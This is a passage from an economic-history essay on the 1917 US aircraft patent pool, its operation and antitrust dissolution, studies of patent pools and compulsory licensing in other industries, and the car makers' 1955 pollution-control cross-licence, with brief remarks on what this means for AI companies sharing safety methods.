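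Wright-Martin also had no other market to turn to, since the rider allowed the government to take over civil uses as well. Britain and France had been important customers for American aircraft, but by the spring of 1917 they were asking Washington to supply the planes. If the company had offended the American government, it could not have counted on foreign orders to replace the lost contracts.

The manufacturers had become dependent on the government, as the end of the war showed. Within days of the armistice in November 1918, the government cancelled $100 million of contracts, which cut the industry to an estimated tenth of its wartime size. Two months later, the lawyer H. Snowden Marshall, who had led an official inquiry into aircraft production, told manufacturers at the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's banquet that "the only present customer is Uncle Sam," according to the association's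 printed version of his speech.

But the government also needed the manufacturers. Condemning a patent would give it the right to use an invention, but not the factories, drawings and trained workers it needed within months, and Curtiss had more of those than anyone. The rider was also poorly suited to minor patents, because it covered only "basic" ones, while Bittlingmayer counts 130 patents in the pool in 1917. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a conference paper about the association's early years, explains that the agreement gave the government access to many patents without separate negotiations or long suits in the Court of Claims.

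This gave the patent owners some bargaining power, and the royalty limits reflect it. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could receive up to $4 million between them, four times what Congress had set aside to buy their patents.

That makes it hard to accept Katznelson and Howells's strongest claim, that the government "commandeered" the patents. They are right that it used its power as a buyer to push the royalty far below the 5% Wright-Martin wanted. But if the investors had paid $500,000 or less for the Wright patent, they stood to receive at least four times their money. A lower royalty per aircraft was also easier to justify once the expected number of aircraft had risen from 3,000 to 20,000, because the cost of the invention had not changed.

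### The "air trust"

On 14 August, three weeks after the agreement was made, a group of aviation enthusiasts called the Aeronautical Society of America sent President Wilson a telegram calling the agreement an aircraft trust, meaning an illegal monopoly. Wilson did not know what the society was referring to. The complaint went to William Durand, the engineer who had chaired the patent subcommittee during the final talks.

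The society's president, F. W. Barker, argued that large manufacturers would profit from the arrangement at the expense of small ones, and that no aircraft patent yet granted justified such payments. He also objected that nobody had asked the Justice Department whether the agreement was legal, and that NACA had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Durand exchanged several letters with him and then refused to write any more. Newspapers took up the accusation, and some defenders of the pool claimed that its critics were paid by America's enemies.

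Barker was right about the Justice Department, since no competition official had reviewed the terms that competing manufacturers agreed on in talks run by a research committee. His claim that the pool would keep small companies out was weaker. Any reputable manufacturer with government aircraft work could join, and the fee was far lower than what the two patent owners had been demanding separately. But NASA's history concludes that even the pool's keenest defenders could not deny that it favoured large established companies over independent inventors.

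NACA then asked the Justice Department for an opinion. On 6 October the attorney general, Thomas Gregory, concluded that the agreement did not violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *Clearing Away All Obstacles* described the decision as removing a possible serious obstacle to aircraft production.

Gregory's opinion was valuable to the manufacturers. The Wright company had reportedly given up a merger with Curtiss's company in 1916 for fear of antitrust law, and now the Attorney General had approved a deal between them. But he belonged to the administration that had arranged the deal and urgently needed the aircraft. His opinion was also not a court ruling, and it did not prevent the Justice Department from suing the association in 1972.

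### The government asks for more

Complaints about the $200 fee continued after the opinion. The government's Bureau of Aircraft Production asked three patent lawyers to examine the agreement. They concluded that both main patents were valid and that their owners were entitled to the royalties. Even so, according to Bittlingmayer, the secretary of the navy again raised the possibility of condemnation and suggested lower payments. In April 1918 the manufacturers and patent owners signed an amendment that halved the royalties.

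According to the association's year book, however, the association reduced the royalties to save the government money now that production had increased so much, and the secretary of the navy acknowledged the reduction on 28 March. The year book does not mention condemnation. The accounts are compatible, since a company under threat may well prefer to describe a concession as a gift. NASA's history calls the cut a tacit admission that the original terms had been too generous. That is possible, but the government would have had reason to ask for a reduction even if the terms had been fair. By then the patent owners were building aircraft on government contracts and had even more to lose from a dispute.

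In return, the War and Navy Departments promised to pay the reduced royalty on any aircraft that they built themselves or ordered from companies outside the association. The $2 million limits also remained, so the owners could still collect the full amount, though manufacturers would have to build twice as many aircraft.

### How far the pool was compulsory

The 1917 cross-licence was a private contract, and a manufacturer could legally refuse to sign it. The pool did not involve a compulsory licence in the legal sense, because the government never permitted anyone to use a patent against its owner's wishes. The government did not condemn any patents either.

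Calling Wright-Martin's decision "voluntary" would be just as misleading. The company accepted a fraction of the royalty it had asked for, while two cabinet secretaries had the legal power and the money to take its patent. After it signed, they used that power again to get a lower price. The word fits Curtiss much better, since Curtiss escaped a lawsuit and gained a royalty. Most of the others were choosing between a modest fee and two larger demands, and war contracts gave them another reason to sign.

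The manufacturers also gave one another more than the government could have taken from them. The rider applied to basic patents that officials considered necessary. Under the contract, each member shared all its aircraft patents, including any it obtained later. The government could not have condemned patents on inventions that had not yet been made.

The government mainly forced a price on Wright-Martin, which had been offering licences since December and was willing to sell the patent outright in February. Officials never had to use the threat against an owner who wanted to keep an invention from its rivals, whatever they offered to pay.

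## The terms of the aircraft agreement and how it worked until 1975

The contract manufacturers signed in July 1917 charged members for using the Wright and Curtiss patents and let them use almost every other aircraft patent for free. With amendments, it lasted 58 years, although both patents behind the dispute had expired by 1933. Its later decades show how permanent sharing worked among competitors who no longer had that dispute to settle.

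### What members paid and what they got

Besides the $200 fee on each aircraft, a manufacturer paid $1,000 to join the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Bittlingmayer gives the division of the $200:

| Recipient | Amount per aircraft | When the payments ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | When it had received $2 million, or its patent expired in 1923 |
| Curtiss | $40, rising to $175 once payments to Wright-Martin ended | When it had received $2 million, or its patent expired in 1933 |
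| The association | $25 | No fixed date |

By the time Wright-Martin reached its limit, after 14,815 aircraft, Curtiss would have received about $593,000. Curtiss would then need royalties on another 8,042 aircraft at the higher rate to collect the rest of its $2 million. The government's wartime programme of 20,000 aircraft would have come close to paying off both patents. In effect, the manufacturers were buying the two patents in instalments, at a total price that would not rise if the war lasted longer than expected.

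The association spent its $25 on running costs, on buying patents from outsiders and on other work to develop the industry. It returned anything left over to the members.

Members shared their current and future patents on winged aircraft and fittings such as radiators and fuel tanks. The agreement left out the engine and its accessories, which included propellers, starters and carburettors, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1972). Members had to adjust the boundary as technology changed. They later included winged guided missiles, for example, but kept out plastics and other new materials.

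A member could build another member's invention into its own aircraft but could not sell it as a separate part, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Bell Intercontinental Corp. v. United States* (1967). This let the inventor sell exclusive rights to a parts maker, who would not compete with the other members for other customers.

A member that left the pool lost the right to use the other members' patents, but they kept the right to use its existing patents until those expired. So a company could not use everyone else's patents for years and then withdraw to charge for its own. It could still leave just before obtaining an especially valuable patent, but it would lose access to hundreds of others.

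At first the contract also protected whole designs. If the government ordered one company's design from another, the designer received 1% of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for each model. The members later dropped this clause.

The members cut the fee to $100 per aircraft in April 1918. If all three shares fell by half, Wright-Martin then received $67.50 per aircraft, Curtiss $20 and the association $12.50. At that rate Wright-Martin would have needed about 29,600 aircraft to collect $2 million, or somewhat fewer if we count the aircraft for which members paid the full rate before the cut.

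This is hard to reconcile with the record of payments. Bittlingmayer reports that the pool had paid out $4.36 million in royalties by 1933, including $2 million to each of the two companies. But American factories built about 14,000 aircraft in 1918 and very few after that before the Wright patent expired. Even if the Wright company had taken the entire $100 per aircraft, it would have needed close to 20,000 aircraft to collect $2 million. It may have collected money from some other source, or a later amendment may have extended its payments. The total could also be wrong, since it comes from a statement that one witness, F. H. Russell, gave to a congressional committee.

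### Payment for exceptional patents

Bittlingmayer counts 130 patents in the pool in 1917, while *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* says it "soon included nearly 200." Both could be right if members added about 70 patents in the early years. By 1935 the pool had 750.

Apart from the Wright and Curtiss patents, most patents in the pool earned their owners nothing from other members. An owner who wanted payment for a new patent had to persuade a board of three arbitrators. The association's directors chose one arbitrator, the owner chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody could appeal the board's decision to the courts.

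The board could award a royalty if the invention did something new to aviation, or if it made a known but unused idea commercially practical for the first time. It could also pay for an invention that was "otherwise of striking character" or a "radical departure from previous practice", or if the owner had spent enough on buying or developing the patent to justify payment. Bittlingmayer thinks the members wanted a stricter standard than the patent office used, so that a small improvement could get a patent without earning a royalty.

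From 1929 to 1935, owners took 159 patents to arbitration. The board refused payment for 87, granted it for 51 (37% of those it decided), and had apparently not yet decided the other 21. Owners had presumably brought the patents with the best chance, because they had no reason to bring a hopeless claim. The 51 successful patents were only 7% of all the patents in the pool in 1935.

The awards were also small. Owners other than the Wright and Curtiss companies had received $360,000 by 1933. Even if all of this went to the 51 successful patents, the average was about $7,000 per patent.

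A few inventions did better. In 1940 Bell Aircraft sold the rights to an anti-shimmy device, which stops an aircraft's wheels from wobbling, to a car parts maker called Houde. The sale was exclusive except for the rights of the association's members. Bell obtained its patent the following year, reported it to the association within 30 days and asked for royalties. The board made an award, and later removed the limit on how much Bell could receive. According to the United States Court of Claims, Boeing, Lockheed and Douglas paid Bell about $59,000 for the device between 1953 and 1958. That was about $10,000 a year from three of the largest aircraft makers in the world, which was probably worth having but not enough to finance a research department.

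### When companies prefer to share for nothing

Companies may agree to this because they can gain from free exchange. Bittlingmayer derives a condition for when they do, assuming that the patents already exist.

Suppose a company's patents are worth V in total to the other manufacturers, and their patents are worth W to the company. If everyone charges royalties, the company collects only part of V, which we can call αV, because it can't tell exactly how much each user would pay and any single price drives some users away. After paying royalties to the others, it also keeps part of W, which we can call βW. Its total gain is αV + βW.

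If everyone shares for nothing, the company gets all of W. But its own patents may become less valuable to it, because its rivals can now use them. If this loss is D, it ends up with W − D. Free exchange is better for the company when W − D is more than αV + βW, which we can rearrange as:

αV + D < (1 − β)W

The left side is what the company gives up by sharing, and the right side is what it saves in royalties and gains from using patents it would otherwise have done without.

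Bittlingmayer considers the case where α and β are both 3/8, so charging royalties wastes the remaining quarter of the benefit. If D is zero, the company prefers free exchange whenever W is more than 60% of V, since 3/8 divided by 5/8 is 0.6. So a company can gain from sharing even if it contributes considerably more than it receives.

Suppose three manufacturers each have a patent worth 1 to each of the others, so V and W are both 2. With royalties, each company gets 0.75 from its own patent and 0.75 from the others' patents, or 1.5 in total. With free exchange it gets 2, so all three agree to share. But if the others' patents are worth only 1 in total to one of the companies, that company would get 1.125 with royalties and 1 with free exchange. It would refuse to share unless the others paid it to join.

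The threshold doesn't depend much on the exact fractions. In the earlier kettle example, a single patent owner collected half the possible benefit, buyers got a quarter and the rest was lost, which gives a threshold of 67%. But if owners could charge every user the most that user would pay, with no benefit lost, the threshold would rise to 100%, and no company would share unless it received at least as much as it gave.

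The loss D makes a bigger difference. If each of the three equal companies loses 0.5 because its rivals can copy it, free exchange gives each 1.5, the same as royalties would. If the loss is any greater, all three refuse. AI companies could likewise refuse to share safety methods that also gave them a commercial lead.

The condition helps explain the terms of the 1917 contract. The Wright patent was worth a great deal to other manufacturers, but Wright-Martin needed little from most of them, so Wright-Martin had to be paid in money. The contract covered future patents because otherwise each member would have held back its best new invention while still using everyone else's. The arbitration board gave a reason to stay to any member that expected to make an exceptional invention.

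Bittlingmayer attributes the exclusion of engines to who owned the patents. One company could usually make an engine, a brake or an instrument with its own patents and sell it to the aircraft makers. A wing was more likely to combine several companies' inventions, so the risk of hold-up was greater.

An industry-wide contract also saved a lot of negotiation. Twenty companies make 190 pairs, and each pair might have needed a royalty schedule in both directions, or 380 schedules. The contract instead set one group of terms for everyone and created a board to settle disputes.

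### The Wright patent against British surplus aircraft

The agreement stopped members from suing one another over aircraft patents, but they could still sue everyone else. After the war they used this right to keep out cheap imports.

After their war contracts were cancelled, the manufacturers needed civilian customers, but civilians could buy surplus military aircraft for much less than new ones. In 1919 an importer sold Canadian-built versions of a Curtiss training aircraft for $2,275, while Curtiss charged about $5,000 for its own refurbished ones.

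Curtiss sued the importer over 13 patents and lost. During the war, Curtiss had sold the British government the right to build the aircraft in Canada, and the contracts did not prevent anyone from reselling them in the United States.

A much larger supply became available in March 1920. A syndicate run by the British aircraft maker Handley Page bought Britain's entire surplus, about 10,000 aircraft and 35,000 engines, for £1 million and half the revenue from sales. American customs officers charged duty on the price an importer had paid, which was about 1% of the cost of production, so the duty offered almost no protection. The association asked Congress for an emergency law. The House passed one, but the Senate adjourned without considering it.

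Wright Aeronautical, which now owned the Wright patent, instead sued the Interallied Aircraft Corporation in May 1920. Interallied had imported 74 British Avros and six Sopwiths. The British government had bought the Wrights' British patent in 1916, but this gave nobody any rights under the American one. The judge ruled for Wright Aeronautical. Interallied agreed to pay $8,400 in damages, or $300 for each of the 28 Avros it had already sold, plus $300 for each remaining aircraft when it was sold. Interallied could not import any more aircraft and soon went into liquidation.

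Bristol, the French maker Farman, and the importers of an Italian model also had to pay $300 per aircraft. In April 1921 Wright Aeronautical won a permanent injunction against Handley Page and the syndicate. The patent protected American manufacturers until September 1922, when Congress put a 30% duty on imported aircraft, calculated on the cost of making similar aircraft in the United States.

The Wright patent no longer blocked members, but it still restricted outsiders: an importer was therefore paying $300 to use that one patent, while a member paid $100 to use the whole pool. The 1917 contract allowed the higher charge because it barred members from licensing outsiders on better terms than they gave one another, but not on worse ones.

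It is hard to know how much the manufacturers needed this protection. From January to early June 1920, 251 aircraft arrived from England, nearly as many as American factories built in all of 1922. The manufacturers had reason to worry, but also to exaggerate. Their opponents argued that cheap aircraft in the hands of former military pilots would create a civilian market, which would eventually have helped the manufacturers too.

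### Two decades of investigations and a new contract

Complaints about an "air trust" continued long after the attorney general approved the agreement in 1917. A presidential commission under Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, investigated the pool and cleared it. A congressional committee also cleared it after hearings in 1924. James Martin, one of the main accusers at those hearings, also brought an antitrust suit against the association, but a court dismissed it.

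In January 1935 a federal commission described the agreement as "the very antithesis of monopoly". Another investigation that year also left it intact. Russell told Congress that there had been at least 20 investigations since 1917.

This record counts in the pool's favour, but the investigators were mostly addressing the charge that a few companies had taken control of the industry and its military contracts. A company that wanted to build aircraft could join the pool, which is good evidence against that charge, but the pool could still have given its members less reason to do research.

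The members replaced the 1917 contract with an amended one dated 31 December 1928. They continued to share present and future aircraft patents, with a board to decide exceptional cases. When the Curtiss patent expired in 1933, the association cut its charge to 0.25%, which was enough to cover its running costs, and in 1935 it cut the charge again to 0.125%. If these percentages applied to the price of an aircraft, the charge on a $20,000 aircraft was $50 and then $25.

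The 1928 contract also barred members from acquiring rights to an outsider's aircraft patent through a deal that would prevent other members from getting similar rights on the same terms. For example, if Boeing bought the right to use an outside inventor's new wing flap, it had to leave Lockheed free to do the same. This clause became an important part of the government's case.

### The lawsuit and the decree

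On 29 March 1972 the Department of Justice sued the association and 20 of its present and former members. In its announcement, the department dated the agreement to 1928 and did not mention that the government had arranged the original pool.

The department accused the companies of agreeing not to compete in research or in buying patents from outside inventors. It noted that the eight largest companies, all members of the association, did 88% of the industry's work on aircraft in 1966. There were hardly any manufacturers outside the association to compete with its members, as there would have been if only a small group of minor manufacturers had shared their patents.

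In a 1973 speech that Bittlingmayer quotes, Donald Baker, a lawyer in the department's antitrust division, called the pool an "insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". A member that did little research could count on using its rivals' inventions, so it had less to fear from falling behind.

In its complaint, the department asked the court to dissolve the association within 60 days and cancel the agreement. It also asked for an order requiring the members to license every patent the agreement had covered, free of charge, to any applicant interested in developing aircraft technology. The department objected to the leading competitors' promise to share whatever they might invent next, but not to companies using one another's inventions without paying, which the free licences would allow.

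The case never went to trial. The companies accepted a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate, and agreed to close the association and cancel the contract. The judge entered the final judgment on 12 November 1975 (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, *Supplementary Order*, 1975).

The companies may have settled because they expected to lose, or because they thought the pool was no longer worth the cost of defending it. When it sued, the department had a list of nine licensing practices it considered illegal, one of which closely resembled the sharing of after-acquired patents. It later abandoned the list. The decree is therefore weak evidence that the pool harmed research, and we have to look at the industry itself.

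### Whether the pool weakened research

In principle, the department was right that free sharing can discourage research. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $100,000 on an invention that would save it $60,000 and save each of four rivals $60,000. If it can collect 3/8 of the rivals' savings in royalties, it gains $90,000 from them and $150,000 in total, so the research is worthwhile. In a free pool it gains only its own $60,000, so it does not go ahead, although the invention would have saved the industry $300,000.

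The arbitration board could solve this by awarding the inventor at least $40,000, and the contract required it to consider development costs. But the manufacturer would have to spend the money first and hope that the board agreed. From 1929 to 1935 the board refused most of the claims it decided.

On the other hand, patents can cause companies to waste money on research. In an example Bittlingmayer gives from another industry, IBM spent millions of dollars getting around Xerox's photocopier patents, and a quarter of the project's budget went to patent lawyers. A pool makes this kind of work unnecessary, so total spending on research could fall without any loss of useful inventions.

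He also argues that sharing patents left the manufacturers plenty of ways to compete. They could cut prices, improve engines and other parts outside the agreement, or combine existing inventions in a better aircraft. As evidence that they did compete, he gives each manufacturer's share of the aircraft in service with American passenger airlines. These are some of his figures:

| Year | Douglas | Boeing | Lockheed | Convair |
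|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0% | 19.0% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 1935 | 17.7% | 28.6% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| 1944 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 1956 | 46.5% | 0.8% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| 1965 | 26.8% | 36.2% | 17.6% | 11.7% |

In nine years, Boeing went from less than 1% of the fleet to the largest share. Since airlines keep aircraft for many years, its share of new sales must have risen even faster. Such a rapid change would be unlikely if the manufacturers had agreed not to compete.

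However, companies can compete hard for customers while doing less research than they otherwise would. The market shares show whose aircraft airlines preferred, and they would have shifted in much the same way if every manufacturer had cut its work on patentable wing designs by a fifth. They also don't cover military aircraft, which made up more than half of the industry's work by value in 1967.

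Bittlingmayer therefore looks at patents too. Members added 303 patents to the pool from 1968 to 1972. Of these, 121 were in the patent office's aerospace category, making up 7.8% of the 1,548 new patents in that category in those years. The pool's share was higher in some narrower fields, including helicopters (9 of 26 patents) and control systems and rudders (9 of 31), but it had no patents in others, such as wheeled landing gear. In the three fields where the pool's share was highest, all but one of the remaining patents belonged to non-members, many of them foreign companies.

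These figures are good evidence that the pool did not control invention in aviation. Anyone could develop a new control system outside it, and most of those who did were outside it. But the figures are poor evidence on the government's main charge, that members lost interest in research because they shared the results. If that were true, members would have obtained few patents. The companies that did nearly all of the country's aircraft work received about a twelfth of its new aerospace patents, so the government could have cited the same figures as proof of harm.

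There are other explanations for the low share. The aerospace category includes balloons and missiles, which many of the other inventors were working on. The count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a vital one, and Bittlingmayer concedes that the pool might have held the only valuable patents in some fields. Most importantly, he has no comparable industry without a pool and no figures for the members' research before they joined, so we can't tell from his data how many patents they would have obtained if they could have charged for them.

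Aircraft improved while the pool existed. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, reports that the cost of flying one seat for one mile fell to a tenth of its 1933 level by 1970. He finds little evidence that patents strongly influenced the pace of innovation. Many of the gains came from small changes to existing aircraft, which companies rarely patented or could not patent. Douglas, for example, lengthened its DC-8 airliner to fit 251 passengers instead of 123. Together with better engines and wings, this cut the cost per seat by more than half.

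A good new aircraft design was also hard to copy, even for a rival that could use all the manufacturer's patents. Boeing spent two and a half years designing its 727 and went through at least nine versions. The 747 cost nearly $2 billion to develop. A competitor to either aircraft still had to design, test and build its own, and by then Boeing would have been selling for years. This head start protected the reward for research much better than a royalty from the arbitration board could. Glenn Curtiss seems to have reached a similar view during his dispute with the Wrights, when he wrote that it might be best to "let the patents go, and go after the business".

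Governments also paid for much of the research through military contracts and public laboratories, so members could fund inventions without charging one another for their patents. The pool is therefore unlikely to have done great damage to research. This funding also makes aircraft a favourable case for free sharing, since an industry that relied on patents to pay for its research could have suffered much more.

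Critics have struggled to name inventions that the pool prevented. Bittlingmayer discusses two examples from Floyd Vaughan's 1956 book on the patent system: an independent inventor, rather than a member, produced the jet engine, and members contributed little to advances in military aircraft. But the agreement didn't cover engines, and other countries were developing the jet at the same time. The government itself directed and paid for much of the research on military aircraft.

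The charge about outside inventors is harder to dismiss, and these figures don't address it. Suppose an independent inventor offers Boeing a better wing flap. If Boeing can keep it from its rivals, it might pay $500,000 for the advantage. If Lockheed and Douglas can have it on the same terms, Boeing gains no advantage over them and will pay only for the improvement to its own aircraft. The inventor can sell to all three, but each knows it will lose nothing by waiting. He can't easily go elsewhere either, because members of the association made most American aircraft. The Department of Justice said in its complaint that this trade in patents would have been considerably larger without the agreement, but admitted that it did not know the trade's actual size.

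## What pools and forced licences did to invention in other industries

The aircraft pool's effect on research is hard to judge because nobody knows what the same manufacturers would have invented without it. For other industries, economists have partly solved this problem by comparing technologies covered by a pool or a forced licence with similar ones that were not. In the best-known studies, invention slowed after companies pooled their patents, but rose after the government opened one owner's patents to everyone else.

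### Invention under patent pools

The first such test, *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009), compared the sewing machine industry before, during and after its patent pool, which ran from 1856 to 1877. It counted patents and tracked how many stitches a machine could sew per minute, which doesn't depend on how keen companies were to file patents. Patenting and gains in sewing speed both slowed as soon as the pool formed, for members and outsiders alike, and picked up only after it dissolved.

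The recovery is weaker evidence that the pool held back invention than it looks, because the pool ended in 1877, when its last patent expired. Free use of the patents may have done as much for invention as the end of the pool. The slowdown at the start of the pool is stronger evidence, but it may have had other causes. A young technology often improves fastest in its first years, and the Civil War began five years after the pool did.

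Mossoff credits the same pool with an "explosion in productivity and innovation". His examples are mostly about manufacturing and sales. By 1861 Singer was selling more machines in Europe than in the United States, and its factories later became a model of mass production for other industries. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since an industry can get much better at making and selling a machine while the machine itself improves slowly.

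A later paper, *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013), reports that the sewing machine pool cut the cost of licensing the nine patents that an up-to-date machine needed, as Cournot's reasoning about separate owners predicts. But members paid lower fees than outsiders and ran less risk of a lawsuit, so new companies turned to technically inferior designs that avoided the patents. Despite lowering the cost of licences, the pool appears to have discouraged invention.

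Most of the 2013 paper is about pools that formed in 20 industries in the 1930s, when the New Deal exempted much of American business from antitrust law. Lampe and Moser collected 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 and sorted them by the patent office's narrow technical categories. They compared 433 categories that contained a pooled patent with 828 that patent examiners had marked as closely related. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until the pools formed.

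The method subtracts the change in related categories from the change in pooled ones. If applications fell from ten a year to seven in a pooled category, and from ten to nine in a related one, we would attribute two of the three lost applications to the pool. By this kind of comparison, inventors filed 14% fewer applications in a category for each additional patent that a pool contained. The decline grew gradually and was consistently clear from the sixth year.

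Companies in a pool may have less need for defensive patents, so fewer applications might not mean fewer inventions. When Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, the decline shrank from 14% to 11%, so some of the missing patents were minor, but most of the effect remained. Inventors may also have moved into the related categories, which would exaggerate the gap. However, patenting there rose slightly at first and then fell as well, so if anything the comparison probably understates the damage.

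The decline came almost entirely from categories where a pool combined the patents of companies that had been competing to improve the same technology. Lower fees and fewer lawsuits should have helped all the pooled categories, but pooling removed competition between rivals only in this group. In the early 1930s, for example, Kodak and Technicolor were each trying to develop a single-strip colour film to replace the expensive three-strip process that Technicolor dominated. They pooled their patents in 1934, and work on the single strip slowed down.

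Invention fell in the 1930s industries even though roughly 97% of the patents in the study came from companies outside the pools. This weakens Bittlingmayer's argument that the aircraft pool had not suppressed invention. His evidence was that non-members obtained the great majority of new aerospace patents, but outsiders' share was even larger in the 1930s industries. The prospect of facing all of a pool's members together in court may have deterred those outsiders.

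We can't use the 14% figure to predict what a supervised pool would do. The 1930s pools formed while competition law was barely in force, and many did more than share patents. One glass industry pool had over 600 patents on machinery that made 94% of American glass containers. It set production quotas and barred licensees from adopting competing technologies. The aircraft contract did neither. Lampe and Moser also cite studies of later pools with mixed results, including signs of faster innovation in compact discs and a decline in innovation in optical disc drives.

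### Invention under forced licences

During the First World War, the US government seized patents from German companies, and the Chemical Foundation later licensed many of them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare categories in which American firms had licensed a German patent with other chemical categories. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% in the licensed categories, although the increase took several years to appear.

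American firms chose which patents to license, and they presumably chose fields where they already planned to do research. Moser and Voena tried to allow for this by also looking at every German patent available for licensing, whether or not anyone licensed it. The more important limit for policy is that they measured invention by Americans, so a rise doesn't show what the German owners would have done with the American market if they had kept their patents.

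The Bell telephone company is a better guide to what happens when a government opens a domestic company's patents. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust suit with a consent decree that required it to license all its existing American patents, nearly 8,000, royalty-free. It could charge a reasonable fee for later patents, but it had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents and other companies' patents of the same age and in the same technical fields. In the first five years after the decree, other companies' citations to Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. A citation is only a reference to earlier work, so this is not quite the same as a 17% rise in invention.

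All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival that used Bell's patents for free had almost nobody to sell a telephone exchange to. Bell was not allowed to compete in other industries, so companies there could use its inventions without having to compete with it.

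### Why the results differ

Both forced licences mainly helped companies that had been shut out. American chemical firms could work with German dyes and drugs, and electronics companies could build on Bell's research. The sewing machine pool gave the best terms to the companies that were already strongest. Companies outside the pool could get a licence, but the price made it harder for them to compete with members.

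The forced licences also dealt mostly with inventions that already existed. Bell had to license its old patents for free, but it could expect to earn something from new ones. A pool that covers patents its members acquire later removes much of that reward. The American chemical firms started from the same German patents but had no agreement to share future ones, so each had a strong reason to get ahead of the others.

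No study isolated any one of these conditions, so we can't say how much each matters. The evidence on rivalry is probably the strongest, because Lampe and Moser found such different results within the same set of pools. But the studies all count patents or citations in ordinary commercial industries, where a company with a better product can expect to sell more of it. Many safety methods cost money without attracting customers. The closest historical parallel is an agreement among American car makers on equipment to reduce smog.

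### The car makers' agreement on pollution controls

By the early 1950s researchers had identified cars as a main cause of the smog over Los Angeles. On 1 July 1955 the American car makers signed a cross-licence that let them use one another's patents on pollution-control devices without paying royalties. They also agreed to exchange all their technical data on those devices through a subcommittee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

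The arrangement went further than the aircraft contract in one important way. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's opinion in later lawsuits over the smog, no company could publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed, so one reluctant member could hold back the rest.

The main dispute was over a simple device called positive crankcase ventilation. When an engine runs, some unburned fuel leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the casing underneath, and older cars let it escape into the air. The device feeds this fuel back into the engine, which burns it. TIME reported in 1969 that General Motors had developed the device and that it cost buyers between $5 and $10. But engines had used the same principle since the 1910s to reduce wear, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery,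 and Bad Faith*, an online history of the device. So patents were hardly an obstacle, and the car makers didn't need a breakthrough to reduce these emissions, only a decision to fit the device.

### The charge of delay

The Justice Department sued the four largest car makers and their association on 10 January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on those controls from outsiders. The government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem, but it alleged that they had used the arrangement to slow the work down.

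The department alleged the car makers could have fitted crankcase ventilation nationwide a year before the 1963 models, but agreed to wait. It also said their executives had lied when they called it technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The car makers then fitted the controls after all, because, the department said, outside companies had developed similar devices.

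TIME named two outside companies with exhaust devices, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. The car makers rejected both companies' systems and adopted two of their own. If the department was right about the executives, the prospect of losing this business to outsiders led the car makers to adopt exhaust devices, which years of shared research had not done.

Fifteen states brought their own suit in 1970. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleged that the car makers jointly assessed any patent outsiders offered them, and that each insisted on terms as good as any other car maker received. This insistence on equal terms resembled the rule on outside patents in the aircraft manufacturers' 1928 contract. The states also said that the car makers had agreed to restrict publicity about their research and to install devices only on a common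 date.

By 1973 the states and other plaintiffs were alleging these delays, as Real summarised them:

| Device and market | When the companies could have fitted it | When they did |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase ventilation, California | 1960 models | 1961 models |
| Crankcase ventilation, nationwide | 1960 models | 1963 models |
| Closed crankcase controls, California | 1961 models | 1 January 1964 |
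| Closed crankcase controls, nationwide | 1961 models | 1968 models |

The alleged delay grew from one year to three. In 1970 the states said the companies could have installed crankcase ventilation nationwide on 1962 models, which would make the delay one year.

### What the courts decided

No court ruled on whether the companies had agreed to delay anything. Before the federal suit, a grand jury investigated for 18 months and indicted no one. The two sides then negotiated a consent decree over eight months. In October 1969 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, approved the decree over the objections of states, cities and counties that wanted a trial. A finding of guilt would have helped them win their own damages. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the judgment the following March.

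Some of the objectors then asked Judge Real to make the car makers fit pollution controls, at their own expense, to cars they had already sold. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay the devices, but he refused the request because he held that antitrust law could be used only to restore competition, not to clean the air. He attributed smog to millions of people driving cars that the companies had competed to sell.

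Real also wrote that the cross-licence itself broke no antitrust law. This matters to anyone designing a patent pool, because it separates permission to use one another's patents from the promises that the car makers attached to it. He called the joint effort "less than spectacular" and said that individual companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends. In a footnote he gave some credence to the theory that industry tackles such problems enthusiastically only when the government makes it profitable to do so.

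The consent decree set a similar limit by barring the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let those restrictions lapse. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, Curtis (1981) set that agreement aside because the department had skipped the public procedures required by law.

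A revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), followed a year later. It allowed joint research but still prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls or to stop companies from making their own statements to regulators. Companies had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to share future patents on pollution controls or restrict publicity about research. They also had to license the patents they had shared before October 1969 to anyone who asked, free of charge. The Justice Department asked for similar free licences in the aircraft case.

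### The defence of the agreement

The car makers denied any wrongdoing. They told Real's court that they might have suffered far more failures if each had worked alone. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the cooperation the government claimed to want.

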